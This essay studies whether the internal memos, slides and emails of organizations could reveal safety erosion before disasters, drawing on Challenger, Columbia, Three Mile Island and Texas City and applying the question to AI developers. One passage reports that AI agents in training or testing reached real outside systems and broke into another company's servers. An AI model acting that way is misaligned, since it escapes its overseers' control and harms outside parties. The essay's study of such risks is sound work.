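# Reading safety erosion in the internal language of AI developers

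## Safety erosion, internal documents and what a warning sign would be

Organizations that run dangerous technology routinely write about its hazards, and investigators read those documents after a major accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the US space shuttle Columbia, includes two statements about the shuttle's fuel tank and its insulating foam. The original design requirements included the rule "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank," with an exception only for material that heating normally wears away. On 31 October 2002, about three weeks after a foot-long chunk of foam had broken off the tank during a launch, a NASA manager presented a slide that described the tank as "safe to fly with no new concerns". NASA had made no change to the tank in response to the foam loss. Eleven weeks after the presentation,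 foam from the same spot hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

Side by side, the sentences show an organization that had stopped treating a hazard as a hazard. But the people who picked them out of some 25 years of paperwork already knew which hazard had killed the crew. Could a reader have noticed the change in November 2002? And could a reader or software notice a similar change today in the internal language of a company that develops AI? Internal language means what people in an organization write to each other at work: messages, emails, memos, slides, reviews, waivers and incident reports. The change to look for is safety erosion, a gradual loosening of safety practice that the organization does not recognize as a change.

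NASA used the slide to clear a different mission, STS-113, which flew in November 2002 and returned safely. The slide's forecast for that flight was correct, so anyone who had raised an alarm over it would have looked wrong until Columbia was lost the following February. Foam had come off that part of the tank on at least six flights before Columbia's last one, and those crews all came home. Eroded safety practices usually don't cause an accident, which is a large part of why they persist.

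### How practice loosens without anyone noticing

The idea that disasters build up slowly inside organizations goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner and his 1978 book *Man-made Disasters*. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* sets out the sequence he found in public inquiry reports. An organization starts with shared beliefs about its hazards and precautions that fit those beliefs. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes what they missed. The disaster and the rescue follow, and afterwards people revise their beliefs.

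Turner gave several reasons why the contradicting events go unnoticed. People hold rigid beliefs, so they focus on a lesser problem and dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information arrives scattered or buried in noise. Precautions go out of date, and nobody notices violations. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, and play down a danger as it emerges. Only some of this would leave written evidence. A dismissed complaint does, and a habit of playing down danger probably does too. Information that never reached the person who needed it is hard to search for, because it leaves only a gap in the record.

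Turner also defined incubation more narrowly than later users of the word tend to. He included only events that people failed to notice or misinterpreted. If staff recognized a warning but responded badly to it, he was inclined to call the result an accident rather than a disaster in his sense. Documents from an incubation period may well record the events, therefore, but the people who wrote them will not have described those events as warnings.

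Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, gave a closer account of how the misreading comes about. She calls it normalization of deviance, the process by which a departure from a safety norm comes to count as normal because nothing bad has followed. She developed the idea from the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she originally chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had listed rule violations and concluded that NASA and its contractor accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan checked the three most controversial of the alleged violations against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that the actions complied with the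 rules, so she discarded her hypothesis and started again.

"Deviance" is therefore a slightly misleading word. NASA departed from an engineering expectation that hot gas would never touch the seals, but people followed the procedures for deciding what to do when something unexpected happened. After a flight, engineers found damage to a seal and treated it as a signal of possible danger. They analyzed it and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew again, the flight succeeded, and the decision became a precedent for accepting a little more damage the next time. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". On her account, hiding information played little part in it, since everyone concerned knew that the seals kept getting damaged, but they came to interpret the damage differently. Some flights came back clean after a repair, which seemed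 to show that the repair had worked. Some damage had a cause that looked unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so frequent that people saw it as routine.

People who follow the rules and believe they are safe have no reason to sound worried in writing. Their documents may show no alarm up until an accident, and outsiders may misunderstand the words in them. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says the official inquiry "did not understand the language" of the managers it questioned. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a NASA document, written before the first shuttle flight, that explained why. Some risk would always remain, so engineers had to state before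 each launch whether they judged it acceptable, and the phrase on a chart meant that someone had completed this procedure.

The word "catastrophe" had also lost its force. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the boosters, used it in a July 1985 memo about the seals, and after the accident the memo seemed prophetic. But Vaughan argues that inside NASA "catastrophe" was the official name of a category of failure that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, and that managers did not hear it as a strong warning. To tell each other they were really worried, engineers and managers spoke of "a long day" or "a bad day". A search for alarming words would have found the routine uses of "catastrophe" and missed these phrases.

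Vaughan may push this too far in Boisjoly's case. In the same memo, as quoted by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, he also wrote of "my honest and very real fear" that the company could lose a flight, which was not a category in any tracking system. He objected to Vaughan's account when he read it in draft ("You make us sound like puppets"). So some people did write with open fear before Challenger, and a careful reader could have distinguished their words from the formulas around them. But only a few people wrote this way, they did so late, and there was a great deal of calm prose around what they wrote.

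### Three claims that are easy to run together

The hope that internal language could give early warning rests on three separate claims:

1. Language reflects practice. When people begin to treat a hazard as routine, they begin to write about it as routine.
2. A change in language comes before failure, and is less common where no failure follows. A feature of internal language that meets both conditions is a linguistic precursor.
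3. Someone can spot the change without knowing how things turned out.

Accident reports mostly support the claim that language reflects practice, and they are fairly good evidence because investigators can compare a document's wording with what people did at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could show that managers who wrote about foam as a maintenance matter also scheduled flights as if it were one. But even in accident reports, wording doesn't always track practice closely. The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared on charts both for seals that were failing and for parts that never gave trouble.

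The reports can establish that the change came before failure within one organization. They cannot show that the same change is rarer in organizations that did not fail, because those organizations keep their documents private and nobody holds public inquiries into them. *Barry Turner* quotes the American sociologist Charles Perrow on this point: investigations "examine only systems that failed", and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not. Newer work has the same problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares Challenger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and says that these cases were chosen for their unusually full records. It acknowledges that they show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

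Early warning depends on the remaining claim, that someone can spot the change before the outcome is known, and accident reports offer almost no evidence on it. Investigators write them knowing the outcome and choose their evidence accordingly. Vaughan traced how this happened in the Challenger inquiry, whose members she thought were sincerely trying to find out what had gone wrong but had only three months. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the telephone conference on the eve of the launch, the commission called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those in favor. It examined only the charts for the boosters, so "acceptable risk" looked peculiar to the part that failed. To cope with the volume of documents, members searched a database for keywords and names, which gave them passages without their context.

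Vaughan drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and spent most of a decade on her study, much of it learning what NASA's words meant to the people who used them. But she went to the archive because a shuttle had exploded, so she already knew the outcome when she read the documents. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly using knowledge available only in hindsight.

Some of the evidence of safety erosion before the Columbia accident did not depend on knowing the outcome. When NASA classified a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, it had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. It had given that status to every earlier loss of foam that it knew about from the same part of the tank, but in October 2002 it withheld the status from a new loss, against the recommendation of its own photographic analysts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board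 also found that the "safe to fly" slide misstated the history of the tank's design. Anyone with access to the files could have established both facts that autumn, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to look there. The shuttle program made a great many classification decisions, and the Board knew which one to examine because it was investigating after the accident.

### Terms for judging a detector

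Suppose a system of human readers, software or both searches internal language for signs, which are features listed in advance. When it finds enough of them, it flags the passage, team or period for a person to review. Four terms describe how well such a system performs, and a fifth describes how testing it on past accidents can mislead.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags.
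- *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves unflagged.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be real cases.
- The *base rate* is how common real cases are among everything the system reads.
- *Hindsight bias* is people's tendency to see earlier evidence as clearer than it was once they know the outcome.

A sensitive warning sign is of little use if it also appears in harmless cases. A system keyed to the phrase "acceptable risk" would have flagged the booster charts before Challenger, but also the risk charts for every other part of the shuttle. An inquiry into one failure can confirm that a sign was present, which bears on sensitivity, but it provides very little evidence about specificity because it seldom examines the harmless cases.

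All of these measures except hindsight bias depend on what counts as a real case. If only accidents count, a flag on the October 2002 slide was a false alarm, because STS-113 returned safely. If loosened practice counts, the flag was correct regardless of how the flight ended. The second definition is the right one for safety erosion, but it is harder to apply. An explosion shows that there has been an accident, but no comparable event shows that a team's standards have slipped, so someone has to judge that, preferably from evidence other than the text the system has just read.

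### Why the question is live for AI developers

AI companies had serious incidents of their own in 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, describe how AI agents in training or testing at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute reached real outside systems between May and September. OpenAI staff had noticed problem behavior weeks before agents broke into another company's servers. Lemieux and Abouzeid see this as an incubation period in Turner's sense, but they treat normalization of deviance at OpenAI only as a hypothesis. Barkett and colleagues go further and argue that an AI developer can complete every one of its safety processes and still drift toward failure. If so, a clean compliance record would not show that a developer is safe. Outsiders have also begun to work inside the companies while the outcome is still open, whereas accident investigators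 start after the accident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like access". Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

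## What the shuttle records showed: Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle papers can still be read in the order NASA and its contractors wrote them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out, flight by flight, what NASA's launch reviews recorded about the seals that eventually failed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed the history of the foam. Engineers wrote increasingly worried memos about the seals before Challenger, but nobody wrote a similar series of memos about the foam before Columbia's last launch, and that difference matters to anyone building a detector.

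### The seals in the launch reviews

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two O-rings (rubber rings a little over a quarter of an inch thick) sealed each joint against the burning gas, with the second ring as a backup in case the first failed. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

Some of the harshest language about the joint dates from before the shuttle first flew. In 1977 a pressure test showed the joint opening slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that making no change to the design was "unacceptable". In two memos he drafted for his branch chief to sign, he warned of "catastrophic failure" in January 1978 and called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" a year later. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found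 no reply to either memo. NASA later adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the joint. Alarm can therefore rise and fall years before an accident, and the fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone fixed the problem.

Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractor and ended at headquarters. The table gives the wording about O-ring damage at one or more levels of these reviews, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recorded it. Codes such as 61-B are flight numbers.

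| Review | Damage on a recent flight | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1982 | First burn, 0.053 inch deep | None |
| March 1984 | Burns in two joints, up to 0.040 inch | "acceptable" erosion |
| September 1984 | Burns up to 0.046 inch, and the first soot behind a ring | "allowable" erosion |
| February 1985 | Hot gas past the first ring in four joints | "acceptable risk" |
| July 1985 | 0.171 inch burned from a first ring and 0.032 inch from its backup | "closed" |
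| September 1985 | Burns up to 0.064 inch | "within experience base" |
| December 1985 | Burns in two joints, and gas past one ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| January 1986 | Burns in two joints, and gas past a ring in a third | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

In March 1984, the reviewers at least had an argument for calling the damage "acceptable". Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring missing 0.095 inch, about five percent more, had still held three times the motor's pressure. But after the reviews had accepted the damage, Marshall asked Thiokol to find out whether it was acceptable and, if so, why. Headquarters had decided that this work did not have to be finished before the next launch. Thiokol gave its full answer in August 1985, nine flights later.

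"Within experience base" is a different kind of justification because it compares new damage only with old damage. Once NASA had accepted the 0.171-inch burn, which was far beyond the predicted maximum, nearly anything smaller counted as familiar. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the experience base to "an elastic waistband". The phrase also affected tracking, because NASA's system followed only anomalies outside the range of earlier flights. A serious problem could therefore drop out of the system if it happened often enough.

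In the last two rows, the December entry is stronger evidence than the January one. On 2 December 1985 a lower-level board heard about the burns on flight 61-B, but nine days later headquarters heard that the flight had no anomalies. A careful reader of both documents could have caught the contradiction that week. The January entry came only three days after flight 61-C launched, and the lower reviews had taken place before anyone could inspect its boosters.

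Reports also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, the Shuttle Projects Office saw an 18-page analysis that included a warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. Nine days later, headquarters saw a one-page version that did not mention temperature. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, in which an organization's layers, and each layer's reliance on the one below for information, hide how serious a problem is from the people who oversee it. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, because a meeting about the whole shuttle needs short summaries, and the people writing them thought the seals were a minor matter. A detector that read only the headquarters slides would have found very little evidence of the problem.

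Anyone with both documents could also have seen that they were inconsistent about whether the joint had a reliable backup seal. In December 1982 Marshall changed the joint's official status from "Criticality 1R" to "Criticality 1", which meant that NASA could no longer count on the second ring as a backup. The program's rules required backups, so in March 1983 headquarters approved a waiver, a formal permission to fly without meeting the requirement. Two NASA officials told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that headquarters did this so the next flight could go ahead, though the man who signed the waiver denied any connection. Two years later, Thiokol still called the second ring "a redundant seal" in its launch charts, so the case for flying depended on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on.

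### What engineers wrote outside the reviews

Memos at Thiokol became more urgent during the period when the review entries were getting shorter. In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed and the backup had begun to burn. Roger Boisjoly wrote his memo of 31 July, with its "honest and very real fear", in response to this finding. He criticized the "mistakenly accepted position" of flying "without fear of failure" while studies continued, and said that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between segments, whether the joint held would be "a jump ball". In August his colleague Arnold Thompson wrote that the problem "has lately become acute". On 1 October Robert Ebeling, who managed the booster's ignition system, opened a report with "HELP!"

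Only some of this language is about danger. Ebeling's report is largely about obstruction. He complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the seal task force, that other departments resisted, and that the group was producing "more instructional paper than engineering data". Boisjoly wrote again three days later about the lack of management support. Someone searching for expressions of fear would find the July memo, but might dismiss October's complaints about staffing and paperwork as ordinary office friction.

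Dorothy Winsor (1988), in *Communication Failures Contributing to the Challenger Accident*, closely read memos and letters from Thiokol and Marshall. She found that managers and engineers saw the same facts differently, and that people had trouble sending and accepting bad news, particularly when it had to go to superiors or outsiders. Her account fits the way the temperature warning got lost between two meetings, but it fits less well with Ray's blunt memos of 1978 and 1979, which went up the hierarchy and still got no answer.

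The same manager could both raise concerns and offer reassurance. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, presented much of the reassuring material in the reviews. Yet in January 1985 he had sent an urgent message demanding a recap of every case of seal damage, and that July he imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar to flying until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger's last. The senior managers above him did not know about the constraint.

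Thiokol's August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters concluded that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical", but on the same page it recommended that it was "safe to continue flying existing design" if the joints passed certain checks. In December Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the task force still trying to repair the joint, wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the problem in the tracking system. The commission's chairman asked him why he would close a problem he was still working on, and Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He explained that closure normally meant someone had corrected the fault and verified the correction. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, a clerk recorded that the "problem is considered closed". Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake and that he had rejected the request.

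The word "closed" is therefore a poor sign of safety erosion by itself, since a tracking system should contain thousands of closures. A closure without a repair is a better sign, but a reader would have to compare the tracking entry with the task force's own reports, which described unfinished tests, to find it.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest seals on any previous flight had been 53 degrees. In a telephone conference, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

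George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he may have used some of those words. He explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's people went off the line to confer. Boisjoly and Thompson kept objecting, and a senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

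Lund gave the clearest account of how the burden of proof moved. Marshall had always made him show that the boosters were ready. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the motor would fail. Lund said he did not realize the roles had switched until several days after the meeting. Boisjoly described the same reversal. When people on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the existing data.

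Other participants heard an ordinary technical argument, and Hardy thought the discussion was like many earlier ones about readiness. Thiokol's case had a flaw, because hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75 degrees. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) reports that all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers. The missing evidence was in NASA's own records. During the conference, people looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

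Two studies examine the language of exchanges like these. Patrick Moore (1992), in *When Politeness Is Fatal*, applied a linguistic theory of politeness to communication before the launch and argued that deference toward superiors weakened the engineers' warnings. Carl Herndl, Barbara Fennell and Carolyn Miller (1991), in *Understanding Failures in Organizational Discourse*, analyzed the arguments in documents from Challenger and from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They found that Challenger's engineers argued from the physical behavior of the seals, while managers argued from the program's record and procedures. This difference in evidence seems to explain the telephone conference better than politeness does. Boisjoly was direct with his managers and showed them photographs of soot, but he could not get them to treat the soot as proof.

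A text detector would have missed most of this because it was spoken. The written record was a set of charts recommending delay and, later the same night, a one-page fax recommending launch. A reader could have noticed from these that the company had reversed itself within hours without running a new test. The words "appalled" and "next April" and the remark about the two hats are known only because witnesses repeated them to an inquiry.

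### Whether managers knowingly gambled

Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, and the Commission adopted the comparison. In his account, the shuttle flies with damaged seals, nothing happens, and so people lower the standard a little for the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison 17 years later because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's managers thought their reviews had shown the flights to be safe. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in which the Board makes this point, so it restates her view and is not independent support for it.

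Vaughan's evidence is still good. The engineers who opposed the launch had assessed the seals in earlier years and repeatedly recommended flying. She also points out that if the managers had believed in the danger, they could easily have reduced it by launching that afternoon, when the forecast was between 40 and 50 degrees. Even 50 degrees was below Thiokol's proposed limit, so this doesn't fully settle the matter, but it makes it hard to believe that they knew the morning launch was deadly and went ahead anyway. She concludes that the disaster was a mistake and that the people involved were conforming to what NASA expected of them.

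If she is right, people at NASA used the official vocabulary sincerely. The agency's documents were full of "acceptable risk", "acceptable erosion", "anomalies" and "discrepancies", which insiders considered "normal, everyday talk". Because NASA's procedures called for such phrases, counting them would mostly measure how much formal risk assessment an organization does, and a careful organization may do more of it than a careless one.

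The wording can still be informative when read alongside the engineering record. In 1984 "acceptable" covered a burn of 0.040 inch, and by the following summer NASA had found reasons to accept one four times as deep. The stated reasons also shrank from a calculation and a laboratory test to just a reference to experience. A reader could notice both changes without knowing that Challenger exploded. These changes might not have set the seals apart from other parts, though, because discussion of any well-understood problem should get shorter over time, and the Presidential Commission traced only the part that had failed.

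### Foam becomes "in family"

NASA's designers expected launch and reentry to damage some of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat, and they budgeted for replacing them. So when foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, NASA classified the damage as maintenance. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan suggests that this early classification may explain why no engineers wrote worried memos about foam as they had about the seals. A program that looked for rising concern might have flagged the seals in 1985, before the Challenger accident, but it would have found nothing to flag about foam before January 2003, even though foam had been breaking a design rule for more than two decades.

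NASA called a familiar anomaly "in family". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes this as a formal classification that NASA introduced after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention. In-family problems unavoidably got less, so a reform meant to prevent another Challenger gave people a new and respectable way to set a hazard aside.

In conversation, people used "in family" more loosely than its definition allowed. The Space Review's *All in the family*, written by someone who worked on the Columbia investigation, describes two nearly opposite uses. The term could mean that a result was within the predicted range, or that it was outside the range but still acceptable, as with foam. People in review meetings also called a matter "in family" to end discussion of it. A young engineer who had learned the second meaning might tell a supervisor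 that something was "in family", and the supervisor might think it had behaved as predicted.

The writer has a "vague recollection", more than 16 years later, that someone, possibly a board member, proposed that the investigators' report recommend banning the phrase "in family". He thinks the chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, refused because it was not their job to tell NASA what language to use. Wayne Hale, who helped lead the shuttle's return to flight, gave The Space Review a firmer account of what happened next. He said that he and the program manager "effectively did ban" the term, and that he wished the investigators had recommended it. A ban could make engineers spell out what they meant. It would also remove the phrase from the record, so a detector trained to look for "in family" would show an improvement whether or not anyone had become more careful about foam.

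The phrase "safety of flight" had a similar effect. In *The Opacity of Risk*, William Ocasio (2005) used historical and archival documents from the shuttle program to trace its vocabulary of safety. He found that the phrase was ambiguous, and that people treated safety as a minimum condition to satisfy rather than something to keep improving. This helps explain how foam could be officially classed as harmless, since a problem that did not count as a "safety-of-flight" issue became a matter of repairs and scheduling. Ocasio's interpretive method depended on knowing how people at NASA used the phrase, which a simple word count would not capture.

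### Sixteen days in January

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and by the next day engineers had film of a large piece of foam hitting the shuttle. This time people wrote about it, in email groups that formed across several NASA centers. A Debris Assessment Team began estimating the damage, and engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

Program managers stopped the first request for pictures, which came from Kennedy Space Center, and apologized to the Defense Department because it had not gone through "proper channels". They then asked the Debris Assessment Team to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out, the team had to prove that the foam had endangered the flight, and only the pictures could have proved it. The burden of proof had shifted the same way on the night before Challenger's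 launch. This time the demand for proof lasted for days and left a record of requests and refusals, so someone watching would have had time to step in.

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, repeatedly described the foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. Vaughan (2006) says in *NASA Revisited* that management reached this conclusion without adequate data. Yet Ham had privately seen a weakness in the reasoning behind it. In an email of 21 January, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced, she told the program manager that the rationale for flying after the previous October's foam loss had been "lousy". That rationale was the basis for the slide that had declared the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns". The official position did not change.

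The engineers' strongest words were in an unsent email. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, had first emailed his manager to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help with images. After learning that management would not ask for any, he drafted a much angrier message that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printed copy to a colleague, but later told investigators that he had not sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Software reading the sent mail would have found the half-joking request but missed the accusation. The team then also softened its formal presentation by leaving out a slide about the need for better images.

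One slide that it did present, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", has become famous. It described the tests behind Crater, the computer model that Boeing engineers had used to estimate the damage to the tiles. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of data, analyzed the slide, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included his analysis in its report. The word "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of model, but was easy to mistake for a reassuring finding about the shuttle. Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that could kill the crew. The most important fact was at the very bottom, in the lowest level of bullet points. The foam that hit Columbia had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the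 test pieces.

The team reported that its analysis was incomplete and uncertain. But the manager who received it thought the Boeing work was rigorous, and he left out the uncertainties when he summarized the presentation aloud for Ham's team. Tufte knew in hindsight which slide to examine. Still, both volumes were on the slide while Columbia was in orbit, and dividing one by the other would have shown that the foam was 640 times the volume of anything in the tests.

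## What the records showed at nuclear, refinery, chemical and drilling companies

Challenger and Columbia were both NASA accidents, and NASA had its own vocabulary, so the patterns in its papers might be peculiar to the agency. Investigators of four other accidents also obtained what people had written beforehand at the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor, at a BP refinery in Texas, at a DuPont chemical plant in West Virginia, and on BP's Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Some of these people were far blunter than anyone at NASA had been about foam. Eight days before the refinery exploded, staff there wrote in its business plan that the refinery would probably kill someone.

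### Five memos about emergency cooling

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An emergency system called high pressure injection started automatically to replace the water. The operators cut it back because a gauge showed plenty of water in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The gauge was misleading in this kind of leak. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

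Operators at a plant in Toledo, Ohio, had made the same mistake on 24 September 1977, but their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors, and over the next year its staff exchanged five memos about what operators should do. Herndl and colleagues reprint all five in their study of the Three Mile Island and Challenger accidents. They build on earlier work on the company by J. C. Mathes.

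An engineer named Kelly sent the first memo on 1 November 1977 to seven managers, five in his own Engineering branch and two in Nuclear Services, the branch that trained operators and wrote their instructions. He began by suggesting that "perhaps we are not giving our customers enough guidance" and ended by asking for the managers' thoughts. In between, he set out the instructions he wanted operators to have, which began "Do not". As Herndl and colleagues point out, Kelly could be direct when he wrote as the company addressing a customer. He hedged only where his words implied that another branch had made a mistake. He doesn't seem to have had much doubt about the reactor, so a program that scored the memo for hedging would have measured his tact.

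Walters, a supervisor in Nuclear Services, replied in a handwritten note nine days later. He said that the Toledo operators had responded "in the correct manner considering how they have been trained". He worried about the opposite danger, that continued pumping would fill the cooling system completely with water and put it under too much pressure. He sent the reply to Kelly and copied one other manager, and the others on Kelly's list never learned that anyone had objected.

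Bert Dunn, who managed the group that analyzed emergency cooling, tried again in February 1978. His memo called the problem "a very serious matter". If the Toledo event had happened at full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. But he addressed the memo to the licensing manager and copied it almost entirely to people in Engineering, although Nuclear Services would have had to issue the instructions. A week later he changed his proposed rule to one that Nuclear Services had suggested and assumed the matter was settled.

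Walters wrote a memo asking another department to resolve the disagreement, and Hallman, a manager in Nuclear Services, signed it on 3 August. The memo described Dunn's proposal as a change in the company's "philosophy" for using the pumps. It listed two questions about pressure and water surges first and mentioned "the possibility of uncovering the core" only near the end. Karrasch, who received the memo, later testified that he thought it raised "rather routine questions", and he passed it to someone else. About seven months later, he said something about it to Hallman at the office water cooler. Hallman didn't understand the answer, and he had not managed to reach Karrasch again when the accident happened.

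Mathes blamed the company's procedures. People sent memos to the wrong readers, presented decisions as if they were just sharing information, and got no feedback. He also thought Kelly should have been more direct. Herndl and colleagues disagree, because Walters's sarcastic reply suggests he already found Kelly too direct. Dunn's memo is a partial test of this dispute. It was very plain, and that got him a revised rule within a week, but still no instruction went out to the plants, so hedging can't be the main reason the warning failed.

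*The Need for Change*, the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, treated Dunn's memo as a missed chance to prevent the accident. It concluded that the fundamental problems were with people and organizations more than with equipment. Dunn told the Commission that if operators had followed his instructions, "we would have had a minor incident".

Herndl and colleagues found almost no difference in vocabulary or grammar between the two branches, so word counts would have been little help here. The branches differed in what they based their arguments on. Engineering used what had happened at Toledo, and Nuclear Services used the training it already gave. Herndl and colleagues had only five memos and call their conclusions suggestive. The history of the question is easy to follow, and anyone keeping a list of unresolved safety questions could have seen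 it. Kelly raised the question in November 1977, Hallman's memo recorded that it was still open nine months later, and nobody answered him in writing.

### A refinery that described its own danger

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and shot out of the top. Its vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) quotes emails, slides, audits and plans from the years before the explosion. This table includes some of the strongest language.

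| Date | Document | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2002 | Study that the site director ordered and London executives saw | "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" |
| 2004 | Managers' investigation of a $30 million fire | "Bad news is not encouraged" |
| July 2004 | Strategy shown to BP's head of refining and marketing | "the shrinking margin for human error" |
| November 2004 | Slides for all site supervisors | "Texas City is not a safe place to work" |
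| January 2005 | Survey by the Telos Group, a safety consultancy | "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" |
| 20 February 2005 | Email from the site's safety manager | "on the verge of something bigger happening" |
| 15 March 2005 | Safety business plan | likely to "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" |

All of these documents stated the problems explicitly, and managers had written or commissioned them. The Telos survey was especially thorough. The head of the refinery had asked for the "brutal facts", and the consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. The consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among those "closest to the valve". The refinery's leaders accepted the findings.

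The prediction in the business plan took less foresight than it appears to have, because it roughly matched the refinery's past record. According to the November slides, 23 workers had died at the site since 1974, about one every 16 months, though fatal accidents were rarer than that because some workers died in the same accident. A 2001 presentation had included a similar forecast, that a worker would die within three or four years unless performance improved, and three people died in 2004.

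These warnings didn't change much because managers thought they were about careless workers. Refineries distinguish personal safety, which means avoiding falls, burns and similar injuries, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. The 2001 presentation had attributed 90 percent of injuries to unsafe acts. The November 2004 slides showed photographs of the dead and then told supervisors to concentrate on following work rules, although two of that year's three major accidents had been process failures. Workers told Telos that their managers were "too worried about seat belts".

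Improving injury rates gave managers reason to feel reassured. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery sent supervisors a summary of the Telos findings. He also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that profits had set a record. The independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in Oil & Gas Journal.

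Baker's panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) also warned that when years pass without an accident, "People can forget to be afraid." That describes the usual course of safety erosion well, but the people closest to the equipment at Texas City were very afraid, and a detector designed to find only growing calm would have missed them.

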